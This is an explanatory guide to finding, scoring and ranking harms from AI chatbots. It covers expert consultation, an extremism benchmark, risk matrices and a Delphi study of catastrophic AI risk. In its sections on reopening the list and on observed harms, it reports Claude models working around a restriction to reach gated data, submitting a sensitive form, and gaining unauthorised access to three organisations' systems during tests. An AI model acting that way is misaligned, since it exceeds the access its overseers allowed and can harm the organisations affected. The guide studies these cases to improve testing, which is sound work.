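Some harms are obvious only to people who do the job every day. An experienced call handler at the housing association might know that tenants play down faults because they fear a bill. A chatbot that takes their descriptions literally would underestimate the danger. Asking staff "What are the risks of AI?" is unlikely to bring this out. It tends to work better to ask about the last time something nearly went wrong, or what new staff always misunderstand.

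Experts can also identify harms caused by too much caution. Anthropic consults ThroughLine, an organisation that specialises in online crisis support, about where and how models should respond when people raise self-harm. Anthropic uses the advice to keep Claude from refusing to engage or misreading the person's intent.

Other harms come from replies that contain nothing wrong. A homework helper that answers every question correctly would pass a test for false information, but its users might learn very little. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues turned ideas from domain experts and existing benchmarks into 809 measures of how a model's behaviour affects people. They tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models did worst on learning and skill development, where they showed the desirable behaviours in 45.9%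 of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in 16.3%.

#### The Elevate benchmark

Developers' lists of harms included extremism long before 2026, mostly as the risk that a model would help attackers. A benchmark that Tech Against Terrorism (2026) launched at the United Nations in July also tests for this risk. Many of the models tested gave meaningful help with making a bomb or planning a mass-casualty attack in response to single, simple questions.

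The Christchurch Call Foundation noticed a different harm and wanted to know what chatbots do while a person's motivation to cause harm is still developing. The foundation grew out of an agreement between governments and technology companies after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 and streamed the attack on Facebook. In the interview *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), the foundation's Mackenzie Rice says that existing safety work concentrated on planning, propaganda and weapons, while her team was interested in what happens earlier.

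The question became pressing as people started to confide in chatbots. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), a report by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, contrasts chatbots with social media, where people often understand the risk as exposure to harmful material. A chatbot may repeatedly agree with a user's grievance without showing them any such material.

The foundation's benchmark, Elevate, tested 11 chatbots in two kinds of scenario. When a simulated user looks for information, it tests whether the chatbot recognises when it should decline to answer fully. When the user expresses a grievance, it tests whether the chatbot avoids pushing them towards an extreme ideology.

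Windeler and Rice's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes how a team based a benchmark's scenarios on open-source intelligence. A panel that included practitioners who work directly with people leaving violent extremism checked whether the scenarios were realistic. The team also held workshops with governments, researchers, civil society and technology platforms, and built the scoring rules around the points on which these groups agreed most.

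They did not agree on everything. Rice says people differ over what harm looks like at this early stage, and some would see intervention as censorship of users who are only venting. A chatbot fails a scenario when a majority of judges fail it, so with five judges, a three-to-two vote counts the same as a unanimous one. A team that borrows this method should keep the individual votes, since a split suggests the definition of harm needs work. It should also watch for over-refusal, because a chatbot that ends every angry conversation could leave the user with only extremists to talk to.

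The evidence that chatbots radicalise people is still indirect. Windeler and Rice cite the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, but there the attacker allegedly used ChatGPT for planning. The ISD study measured chatbots' replies, so it cannot show how often real users become more violent. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's summary of the study, *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, about one in 30 answers from mainstream systems was higher risk, compared with 162 of 180 from a chatbot called Arya. The mainstream models' average risk score also rose from 1.6 to 2.1 during a conversation, although Claude consistently calmed conversations down. These findings are enough to put radicalisation on the list of harms to test for in a companion chatbot, and to use long conversations in those tests.

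Consultation has its own biases. Experts tend to find the harms their own profession deals with, such as extremism for a panel on extremism or liability for a lawyer. Members of the public who come to a meeting usually have free time, good language skills and some trust in the organiser. The housing association would hear more from tenants who never attend if it paid them for an hour of their time and sent an interpreter.

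### When to reopen the list

The team should decide before release which events will make it review the list of harms, because few people volunteer to reopen a finished document. Four events should always be included.

Each new tool lets the application take new actions, any of which could be unsafe. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says that the company expects new types of harm as it launches new ways to use Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which models had internet access. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. The known cases had minimal effects, but none could have happened without web access. If the housing association lets its chatbot order spare parts, the association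 should ask the four hazard analysis questions again for that action.

A new group of users can turn a minor harm into a serious one without any change to the software. Suppose the association takes over a block of flats for elderly people. Some residents may have dementia and forget that they reported a fault, and a week without heating is much more dangerous for elderly people than for most other tenants.

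When an incident happens elsewhere, the team should check whether the same conditions exist in its own setting. According to Windeler and Rice, OpenAI did not contact the local police about the potential threat in the Tumbler Ridge case, despite recommendations from its safety team. Another company might add to its list the harm that its own staff see a credible threat and nobody passes it on. No test of the model's replies would detect this, but the company could test for it with a drill.

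Finally, people may use the product differently from the written description of the setting. This trigger needs a numerical threshold, or the team will argue about whether a change is large enough. For example, a team could sort 200 random conversations a month by purpose and reopen the list if ten or more fit no purpose in the record. The count would reach ten in fewer than one month in 100 if the true share of such conversations were 2%, and in almost every month if it were 10%.

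The team rarely has to start again when it reopens the list. It updates the changed fields in the record, looks for harms that depend on them, and ranks any new entries with the old ones. The review can also remove a harm. If the association decides that a person will handle every message mentioning gas, smoke or feeling ill, several of the chatbot's booking errors become less likely, and the most important test is whether the chatbot passes those messages on.

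## Scoring harms by severity and likelihood

The housing association's hazard analysis could list 60 ways for its repairs chatbot to go wrong, too many to test thoroughly. To rank them, the association has to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, then choose a rule for combining the two estimates, which can determine whether a harm lands at the top or the bottom of the list.

### Expected harm

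The most familiar rule multiplies likelihood by severity. Gasiola and colleagues write it as a sum over all the events that could occur:

expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is one possible harm, P(E) is its probability and s(E) is its severity. The sum is the average harm to expect from the whole application. To rank harms for testing, a team compares the individual terms, which show how much each harm adds to that average.

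Suppose a late repair to a tap has a probability of 1 in 10 and a severity of 10 points, while a gas explosion has a probability of 1 in a million and a severity of 100,000 points. Multiplying probability by severity gives the late repair a score of 0.1 × 10 = 1 point and the explosion a score of 0.000001 × 100,000 = 0.1 points. The late repair therefore ranks higher, although the explosion is 10,000 times as severe, and many people would object to that ranking. Gasiola and colleagues call this the blind spot of expected risk, because an extreme harm can count as a minimal risk if it is rare enough.

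Some people may object because they doubt the estimates, and better data would satisfy them. Nobody can measure a probability of 1 in a million from a short trial, and if the true figure were 1 in 50,000, the explosion would contribute 2 points and move to the top. Others would object even if the figures were exact, because they care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about keeping the average low.

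When one mistake can have several outcomes, a team can multiply each outcome's severity by its likelihood and add the results. Suppose 1,000 customers follow a pharmacy chatbot's wrong advice about combining two medicines. Of these, 900 come to no harm, 99 need hospital treatment and one dies. If a hospital stay scores 100 points and a death scores 10,000, the average is 9.9 + 10 = 19.9 points per customer. Scoring only the most common outcome would give zero, because most customers come to no harm.

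### Severity-first and likelihood-first screening

Two other rules begin by discarding harms below a cut-off on one measure. Under a severity-first rule, a team estimates the severity of every harm, drops the mild ones, and estimates likelihood only for the rest. Under a likelihood-first rule, the team drops improbable harms before considering severity. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the severity-first order can save work, because likelihood is often hard to estimate.

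The table applies both rules to three harms, with invented figures for one year of use. The severity cut-off is 1,000 points and the likelihood cut-off is 1 in 1,000.

| Harm | Likelihood | Severity | Expected harm | Severity-first | Likelihood-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late repair | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 | Dropped | Kept |
| Leak of tenants' records | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 | Kept | Kept |
| Gas explosion | 1 in a million | 100,000 | 0.1 | Kept | Dropped |

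Both teams would test for the leak, but a severity-first team would also test for the explosion, and a likelihood-first team for late repairs. The order matters here because each team screens on one measure and uses the other only to rank the remaining harms. If both teams applied both cut-offs strictly, only the leak would remain in either order.

Experts disagree about whether to screen harms by likelihood or severity first. Screening by likelihood first can drop a disaster from the test list because nobody has seen one yet, while screening by severity first can drop a mild harm that happens so often that its total is large. For example, a late repair with a severity score of 10 adds up to 10,000 points a year if it happens 1,000 times.

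### The unit of likelihood

A likelihood of "one in a million" could apply to a single message, a conversation, a user or a year of use. The choice matters because, as Gasiola and colleagues show, the chance that one interaction with an AI system causes harm is usually low, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during a year can be high.

Let p be the chance of harm in one conversation and n the number of conversations. A single conversation passes without harm with probability 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, all n pass without harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

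chance of at least one harm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1/1,000,000 and n = 1,000,000, the second term is 0.999999 raised to the power of 1,000,000. This is about 0.368, or 1/e, the value that (1 − 1/n)ⁿ approaches as n grows. The chance of at least one harm is therefore about 63%.

| Conversations | Chance of at least one harm | Average number of harms |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
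| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 12 million | 99.999% | 12 |

Software errors are often not independent. If the association's manual contains a mistake about one model of boiler, every tenant with that boiler may get the same wrong answer. Suppose harms still average one per million conversations but always come in groups of ten. The chance of any harm in a million conversations then falls to about 9.5%, but when harm occurs, it affects ten households. The average number of harms is the same in both cases, so it is a safer figure to compare than the chance of any harm.

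Mixing units of likelihood in a list can produce absurd rankings. The gas explosion had a likelihood of 1 in a million per year, which gave an expected harm of 0.1 points a year. If a colleague had meant 1 in a million per conversation, and the chatbot had a million conversations a year, the expected harm would be 100,000 points a year.

For deliberate misuse, one natural way to measure likelihood is per attempt. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) defines likelihood levels this way, with each level covering odds ten times as high as the one below. But a low chance per attempt can still make success likely overall, because the attacker decides how many attempts to make. If a trick works once in 1,000 attempts, someone who uses a script to run it 5,000 times has a 99.3% chance of at least one success.

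The team also needs to decide how to estimate the likelihood of harms it has not observed. Suppose it reads 1,000 test conversations and finds no case of a given harm. The observed rate is zero. A Bayesian estimate, which starts by treating every rate as equally likely and then updates on the test results, is about 0.1%. A cautious team might use the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which is about 0.3%. Over a million conversations, these rates would mean zero, about 1,000 and about 3,000 cases. The team should record which method it used and apply it to every harm on the list.

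### Severity when money does not fit

Severities are easy to compare in a common unit, which is usually money. Money works well for measuring the harm from a flooded kitchen, but less well for a loss of privacy or a denied vote. Courts do sometimes award money for such harms. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which the EU's court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. But when the Commission assessed the likely effects of the AI Act, it concluded that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money.

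The alternative is a scale of ordered levels, each with a description that people can recognise. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015), researchers at the University of Alberta adapted one from Britain's National Health Service:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Very low | Minimal injury that needs little or no treatment, and no time off work |
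| Low | Minor injury or illness that adds 1 to 3 days to a hospital stay |
| Medium | Moderate injury that needs professional treatment or adds 4 to 15 days, or an effect on a small number of patients |
| High | Major injury that leads to long-term disability or adds more than 15 days |
| Very high | Death, several permanent injuries, irreversible effects, or an effect on a large number of patients |

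This scale accounts for reversibility and the number of people affected, as well as pain or cost. Reversibility needs its own question because two harms can look similar at first. A tenant wrongly refused a repair can still get it a week later, but a tenant whose address reaches a violent former partner can't make it secret again.

The number of people used to score severity should include only those harmed by a single event, such as 50,000 tenants whose data is exposed in one leak. If 50,000 tenants each get a wrong answer in a separate conversation, that number belongs in likelihood, and including it in severity as well would count it twice.

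Severity descriptions also have to suit the application. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests bands such as 0–10 deaths and 11–100 deaths. These bands are reasonable for comparing national disasters, but nearly every harm a pharmacy chatbot could cause would fall in the lowest one.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses a five-level scale with separate descriptions for physical injury, financial loss, privacy and other kinds of harm, so a team can rate very different harms on the same scale. However, the lowest level, "negligible", includes financial losses of up to $10,000. A $9,000 loss that might be negligible to a bank could cause a low-income tenant to lose their home.

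A harm's score can depend on how vulnerable the user is. In an experiment by Kempermann and colleagues, the same advice scored about two points lower for highly vulnerable people, which suggests that a score for an average user may be badly wrong for some users. A team can give the vulnerable group a separate entry with its own severity and likelihood, but it should add the entries together before deciding whether the harm as a whole is small enough to ignore.

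### Ranking from ordered levels alone

Ordered levels show that one harm is worse than another, but not how much worse. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) attempts to rank categories of harm using only that information. It uses 816 expert annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC database, which recorded the category of harm and the group that suffered it. It then orders nine groups by severity, from artists and content creators at level 1 to the general public at level 9, with users at level 6 and vulnerable groups at level 7.

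For each category of harm, let f_j be the share of cases at level j, and let M be the number of levels. The researchers plot the levels against the cumulative share of cases and measure the area under the curve, which they call AIH. Each level adds a strip with width f_j and average height (j − ½)/M, so the area works out to

AIH = Σ f_j × (j − ½)/M = (average level − ½)/M

Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harm at 0.73. Financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51. On the nine-level scale, these scores correspond to average levels of about 8.2, 7.1 and 5.1.

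AIH is a rescaled average of severity levels, although Vei and colleagues describe it as a measure of how concentrated harm is. It also treats the steps between levels as equal, and there is no reason to assume this just because the levels are ordered. Suppose minor, moderate and severe harms are scored 1, 2 and 3. A category with five minor and five severe cases has the same average, 2, as a category with ten moderate cases. Both get an AIH of 0.5, even if the severe cases are deaths and the moderate ones are sprained ankles.

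The researchers present their order of the groups as an illustration, but it ranks harms by who suffers them, so a nuisance to the general public counts for more than the death of a vulnerable person. The score also ignores the number of cases in a category, because it uses only shares.

The ranking changed little when the researchers swapped neighbouring groups at random, and its correlation with the original was still at least 0.98 after five swaps. But when they chose the most and least favourable orders for each category, the score for physical harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. The results are therefore robust to small disagreements about the order but not to large ones. A team using the method would do better to apply the levels to the injuries themselves. Vei and colleagues explain how to do this with MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which rates the severity of each incident.

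### Risk matrices and Cox's proof

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each axis typically has three to eight bands, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*. A team estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm and places it in the matching cell, which gives it a rating such as low, medium or high.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) proves that a risk matrix can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one. A blog post by Eight to Late, *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), explains why. On a graph of likelihood against severity, points with the same product of the two lie on a downward-sloping curve. The edges of the matrix's cells are horizontal and vertical, so they cannot follow such a curve, and some points in a higher-rated cell will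 have a smaller product than some points in a lower-rated one.

Suppose severity and likelihood are each scored from 0 to 1, and scores below 0.5 count as low. In the resulting four-cell matrix, a harm that is low on both gets a low rating, a harm that is high on both gets a high rating, and the rest get a medium rating.

| Harm | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
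| A | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.140 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

Harm B has the lowest rating, but its likelihood times severity is more than twice that of A or C. In all three, likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. Among harms with this sum, every one rated medium has a smaller product than every one rated low, so a team would do better to rank them at random. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. Real lists often come close to this pattern, because common harms tend to be mild and severe harms tend to be rare.

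*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox and his colleagues that uses the risk matrix from an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The first loses 52.5 pounds a week, but the second gets the higher risk rating because each of its leaks is larger. A chatbot that gives slightly harmful advice thousands of times a day could get too low a rating for the same reason.

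#### Multiplying the level numbers

Some teams number the severity and likelihood levels from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. Krisper objects that the numbers only show rank order, so their product has no clear meaning. Suppose each level stands for a value ten times as large as the one below. A harm with likelihood 5 and severity 1 carries the same risk as one with 3 for both, since 10⁵ × 10¹ = 10³ × 10³. Multiplying the level numbers gives 5 for the first harm and 9 for the second. Adding them gives 6 for both, which is correct because the level numbers are logarithms. Adding works only if the levels on both scales rise by the same factor.

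The direction of the numbering can also reverse a ranking. If level 1 is the worst instead of the mildest, the same two harms again score 5 and 9, but the lower score now means greater risk. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary of work by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel in the petroleum engineering journal JPT, reports that five of 30 papers on oil and gas numbered their levels this way.

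Adding a third factor can make the score harder to interpret. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to give each hazard a score from 1 to 64. A hazard that is easy to detect gets a lower score. Krisper, discussing a similar method in engineering, asks whether a hazard is really less severe because someone can detect it. Detection helps only if somebody can act in time. For example, the housing association is certain to find out about a gas explosion, but too late to protect the tenants.

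#### What defenders reply

*What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017), by the risk consultant Julian Talbot, accepts Cox's criticisms but argues that they matter less in practice. Talbot replies that no tool can correctly compare more than a small fraction of random pairs of hazards, and that a risk in the top ten needs attention whether it ranks third or fourth. He adds that a matrix gets people talking, which may be more useful than the rating. He thinks most of the flaws matter only when a team uses a matrix alone, without clearly defining each risk and level or comparing costs and benefits.

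This is a good defence of using a matrix to start a discussion. It is weaker when a cut-off decides which harms a team will test for, because a harm wrongly rated low gets no further attention. Talbot is also wrong that adding and multiplying the level numbers give the same priorities. Levels of 5 and 1 tie with 3 and 3 when added, but score lower when multiplied.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on 12 infections transmitted by blood transfusion. The more severe infections were much rarer (correlation −0.81), a pattern that can make a risk matrix fail. The matrix still ranked the real infections in broadly the right order, and reversals appeared only when the researchers added artificial cases that followed the trend in the data. However, risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers recommend using a matrix to inform decisions but not to make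 them.

Careful design can prevent some errors, and Cox worked out conditions under which the top category never contains a smaller risk than the bottom one. According to Eight to Late, only one arrangement of a matrix with three rows, three columns and three ratings meets all his conditions. Cells with the lowest likelihood or the lowest severity get the lowest rating, the cell with the highest likelihood and severity gets the highest, and the rest get the middle rating. Harms that are very severe but very unlikely therefore get the lowest rating. Expected harm can underrate them too, because Cox defines risk the same way, as likelihood times severity. A team worried about rare catastrophes would have to handle them separately.

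*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,699 people in total. When each level was five times the one below, people compared risks better if the levels were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 than if they were labelled 1 to 5. A matrix was not always easier to understand than a short paragraph of text, so a team with only a few harms could write out its estimates instead.

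### The EU AI Act and risk hacking

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act implicitly puts severity ahead of probability, though it gives no formula for combining them. The Act bans some uses, such as live facial recognition by police in public places (with exceptions), regardless of how often they would cause harm. It also lists high-risk uses according to how serious their effects could be. A provider can argue only afterwards that its own system poses no significant risk, partly because harm is unlikely.

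This reading explains the bans better than expected harm would, since a very rare rights violation could have low expected harm. It fits some other rules less well. For example, the ban on exploiting vulnerable people applies only if a system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Gasiola and colleagues treat that likelihood test as a second step after severity. They also argue that the Act weighs risks against a system's purpose and the cost of regulation, so severity is only part of the decision.

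The warning about "risk hacking" applies to any scoring system that lets the organisation being judged choose the definitions. Suppose a health chatbot has two million conversations a year, and one in 500,000 leads to a serious injury. The provider can truthfully report a likelihood of 0.0002% per conversation and call it very low. It could also report an average of four serious injuries a year, with a 98% chance of at least one.

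A reviewer can look for these signs:

- The likelihood has no unit, or the unit is one message when the decision is about a year of use.
- The provider estimates a likelihood of zero because it has seen no cases, but it has examined little data. Gasiola and colleagues point out that this method rewards a provider for collecting less.
- Uncertain likelihoods always come from the low end of the range.
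- One harm appears as several entries, each just small enough to ignore. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting". The provider of the health chatbot could divide its four injuries a year among four types of medicine and report one a year for each.
- Many scores fall just below a cut-off that would trigger more work. The Ministry warns that experts who know the matrix may choose estimates that attract less scrutiny, consciously or not.
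- The provider changed the levels or cut-offs after seeing the scores.
- The severity score assumes a healthy, well-off adult, although the record of the setting lists children or patients among the users.
- The score counts a safeguard as fully effective, but nobody has tested it.

Any of these can have an innocent explanation. A small company may have examined little data because it has few users, and a harm may need several entries because each entry requires different tests. The reviewer can check how much a choice matters by asking for the score under another definition, such as per year instead of per conversation, or with the split entries combined. Gasiola and colleagues likewise recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. If the new score would move a harm from the bottom of the list to the top, the provider should have to justify its definition before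 dropping the test.

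## Whether the worst or the most likely harms should come first

After a team has scored each harm for severity and likelihood, it still has to decide which to test for first. If one harm is terrible but rare and another is mild but common, ranking by severity puts the first one ahead, while ranking by likelihood puts the second one ahead. People also disagree about whether to test for harms that nobody has observed yet, which is a separate question but easy to confuse with this one.

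### The case for likely, observed harms

Goh and colleagues advise organisations to focus on concrete, present-day harms. They accept that existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) matters for the long-term governance of AI, but they think it offers little practical guidance today. They consider unqualified medical advice from a chatbot more urgent because it could hurt someone immediately and expose the chatbot's owner to serious consequences.

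Their advice is practical because a tester can write a question about a drug dose, a doctor can mark the answer, and an engineer can fix the fault. "Existential risk" is too vague for a tester to write a question from. Goh and colleagues similarly focus their tests on simple or common attacks that an average or reasonably knowledgeable user might try.

Another reason to start with present harms is that imagined catastrophes can draw attention away from them. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, complain that such catastrophes have dominated public discussion since the leaders of top AI companies issued warnings in September, and ask what AI is doing to people and their rights now. They also argue that treating risk as a technical property of models favours technical fixes over accountability and remedy. For example, someone wrongly denied a benefit needs a way to appeal as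 well as a better model.

This argument supports prioritizing observed harms over hypothetical ones, but not common harms over rare ones. Wrongful arrests caused by face recognition are a present harm even if they happen only a few times a year.

GovTech's advice also depends on developers testing the underlying models. A team building a government chatbot can leave tests for weapons advice to the model's developer, unless the team adds something relevant, such as a chemistry archive. If the developer followed the same advice, no one would run those tests.

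### Cohere's framework

Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, takes a similar position although it develops its own models. Its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* covers risks that are "known, measured, or observable today". Cohere (2025) announced the first version in February of that year and said it would update the framework. In December 2026 the announcement still presented that version.

The framework rates four harms in business settings, as an illustration:

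| Harm | Setting | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | A model summarises CVs for managers who are hiring | High | High |
| Insecure code | A model writes code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Someone asks a writing assistant for stories containing it | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Someone asks a model for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

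The first two harms are unintentional and the other two are malicious. Cohere considers the malicious ones unlikely because businesses typically control how staff use company systems. It adds that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. The framework doesn't rate the harms for that case. The harm to a child would be just as severe, but both malicious harms would presumably be more likely because members of the public have no employer checking what they type.

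A strict likelihood-first rule would drop the last two rows. Cohere keeps them and names child sexual abuse material among the outputs it tests for. When deciding whether to release a model, it leaves out risks that it calls speculated, such as models helping with nuclear weapons or copying themselves. Cohere is therefore willing to test for rare harms if there is good evidence that they can happen.

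Some of the ratings rest on weak evidence. Cohere rates discrimination as highly likely because there is a lot of research on it, but the amount of research reflects researchers' interest rather than how often the harm occurs. The low ratings depend on controls that a particular customer may not have. Cohere also offers private installations in which it has no access to customers' data. If employees misused one of these, Cohere might never find out, however often it happened.

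Cohere's criticism of research on catastrophic risks is stronger. Cohere argues that many studies don't clearly explain how the harm would occur. Studies of biological weapons, for example, often cover access to information but not the other steps, such as obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work. They also don't systematically compare models with other sources, such as the internet. If an attacker could find the same information with a search engine, blocking the model's answer achieves little.

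That is a good reason to design better tests, such as one that compares people using a model with people using a search engine, but a poor reason to assume that the risk is low. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) agrees that the science is immature, at least for the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control. But she concludes that evidence about the risk should be transparent, because nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement.

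The distinction between speculative and observed risks has also become less clear. Cohere listed autonomy among its examples of speculative risks, but in July 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. A developer that waited for recorded incidents before testing for this risk would have started only after the first break-in.

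Cohere's release rule has a related weakness. Cohere considers a model ready when tests show no significant regression from the previous version, so a new model that has become much better at hacking could pass, as long as it did no worse on the existing tests.

### The case for the worst harms

People who would test for the worst harms first argue that if a harm is irreversible, discovering it after release is too late. This applies even if a team only wants to reduce expected harm. Suppose a council's chatbot gives a wrong answer about bin collections that causes 100 points of harm a week, or 5,200 a year. Residents complain and the council corrects the answer after two weeks, which limits the harm to 200 points. The chatbot also has a 1 in 10 chance of revealing the addresses of people hiding from violent partners, which would cause 52,000 points of harm. The expected harm is again 5,200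 points, but a complaint would come too late to undo the leak. Testing before release could therefore prevent at most 200 points of harm from the bin collection answer, but up to 5,200 points of expected harm from the leak.

The second argument is that the absence of recorded incidents is often weak evidence that a harm is unlikely. If a disaster has a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year, the chance of three years without one is 0.9³, or about 73%. Three years without a disaster would therefore be little evidence that the risk is negligible.

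An empty record is even less informative when harms are poorly reported. Suppose a harm occurs ten times a year, and there is a 5% chance that someone notices each case, connects it with the chatbot and reports it. The chance of a year with no reports is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Public incident records have this problem because reporting is voluntary, as the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* acknowledges. Companies can also miss harms in their own data. Zhang and colleagues found large-scale misuse of Claude that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. An empty record is good evidence that a harm is rare only if the harm had many chances to occur and someone would probably have noticed it.

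A clean record also comes from older models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early argument for testing models for dangerous capabilities, warned that further progress could produce strong skills in cyberattacks or manipulation. If a model had a clean record because it couldn't write a working attack, that record would be little evidence that a more capable successor was safe.

Severity is a problematic first screen because almost any mistake could lead to death through a long enough chain of events. A wrong opening time could make a patient miss an appointment, which could delay a cancer diagnosis. A team needs to require a plausible path from its own product to the harm, or it will end up classing almost every mistake as severe. It also needs some estimate of likelihood, and for catastrophes these estimates come mostly from expert judgement.

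### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, used the Delphi method to collect such judgements. In this method, experts answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, they see the group's answers and other people's anonymous reasons, and can change their minds.

The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds from September to November 2025, which 214 people completed. The experts considered the 24 subdomains of the MIT risk repository but rated the severity of only those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the harm to be over five years.

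A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. In the first scenario, companies and governments carried on as before, and in the second they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

With business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

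| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 10% or less |

Mitigation lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe for all 24 risks, but never below 5%. Five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

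MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) quotes Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, who says that people in nuclear power or aviation would treat risks of this size as intolerable. There are several reasons to be cautious about the figures, most of which the researchers themselves acknowledge:

- The experts specialise in AI risk and do not have track records as forecasters. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do.
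- Worried people may have been more willing to take part. Of the 826 experts whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey.
- The definition covers very different events. A loss of $100 billion is about $12 for each person on Earth, which few people would consider as bad as a million deaths.
- The 10% line is arbitrary, and small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it.
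- The risks overlap. A biological weapon designed with AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Treating the 18 risks as separate 10% chances would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, and MIT Sloan reports the researchers' warning against combining them into a single figure.

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. But one tournament counted only events that killed roughly 800 million people, so its figures are not directly comparable. The researchers say their results are within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms.

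Even an error that large might not change the conclusion for society as a whole. If the experts had overestimated the danger of weapons and cyberattacks a hundredfold, the true chance of catastrophe would be 0.21% rather than 21%. If the catastrophe killed a million people, the expected death toll would still be 2,100.

A testing team can't take its priorities directly from this calculation, because it needs to know how much of the danger its own product contributes. A parking assistant contributes almost none, and testing a chatbot's replies would not measure competition between developers. The researchers did not ask the experts which risks would be easiest to reduce, and they point out that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another.

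The study is more useful for deciding who should test for catastrophes. The experts assigned the most responsibility for nearly every risk to governance bodies, such as regulators, and to developers of general-purpose models. The researchers add that companies further down the supply chain would often act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. This supports GovTech's division of labour but counts against Cohere's decision to leave catastrophic risks out of its own tests.

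### A minimum for severe harms, then expected harm

A team can use different orders for different parts of its budget. It can first give a minimum test to every severe harm possible in its setting, then divide the remaining effort according to expected harm. The second step is ordinary practice. The Delphi researchers cite the international standard ISO 31000, under which organisations rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and spend effort in proportion.

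The minimum is practical because a harm can be rare in use but easy to test for. The likelihood of harm from malware depends on how often someone asks for it, how often the model helps, and how often the help leads to damage. Even when such requests are rare, testers can write their own and measure how often the model helps. If it refuses 300 suitable requests in a row, it probably helps with fewer than 1% of such requests (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

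Suppose a company can grade 6,000 replies and has found eight severe harms that its product could plausibly cause. It sets a minimum of 300 prompts for each severe harm, which uses 2,400 replies. It divides the other 3,600 among all the harms on its list, including the severe ones, according to expected harm. The company can stop testing for a harm early if the result is already clear. If a model fails 30 of the first 50 prompts about drug doses, fixing the model is more useful than running another 500 prompts.

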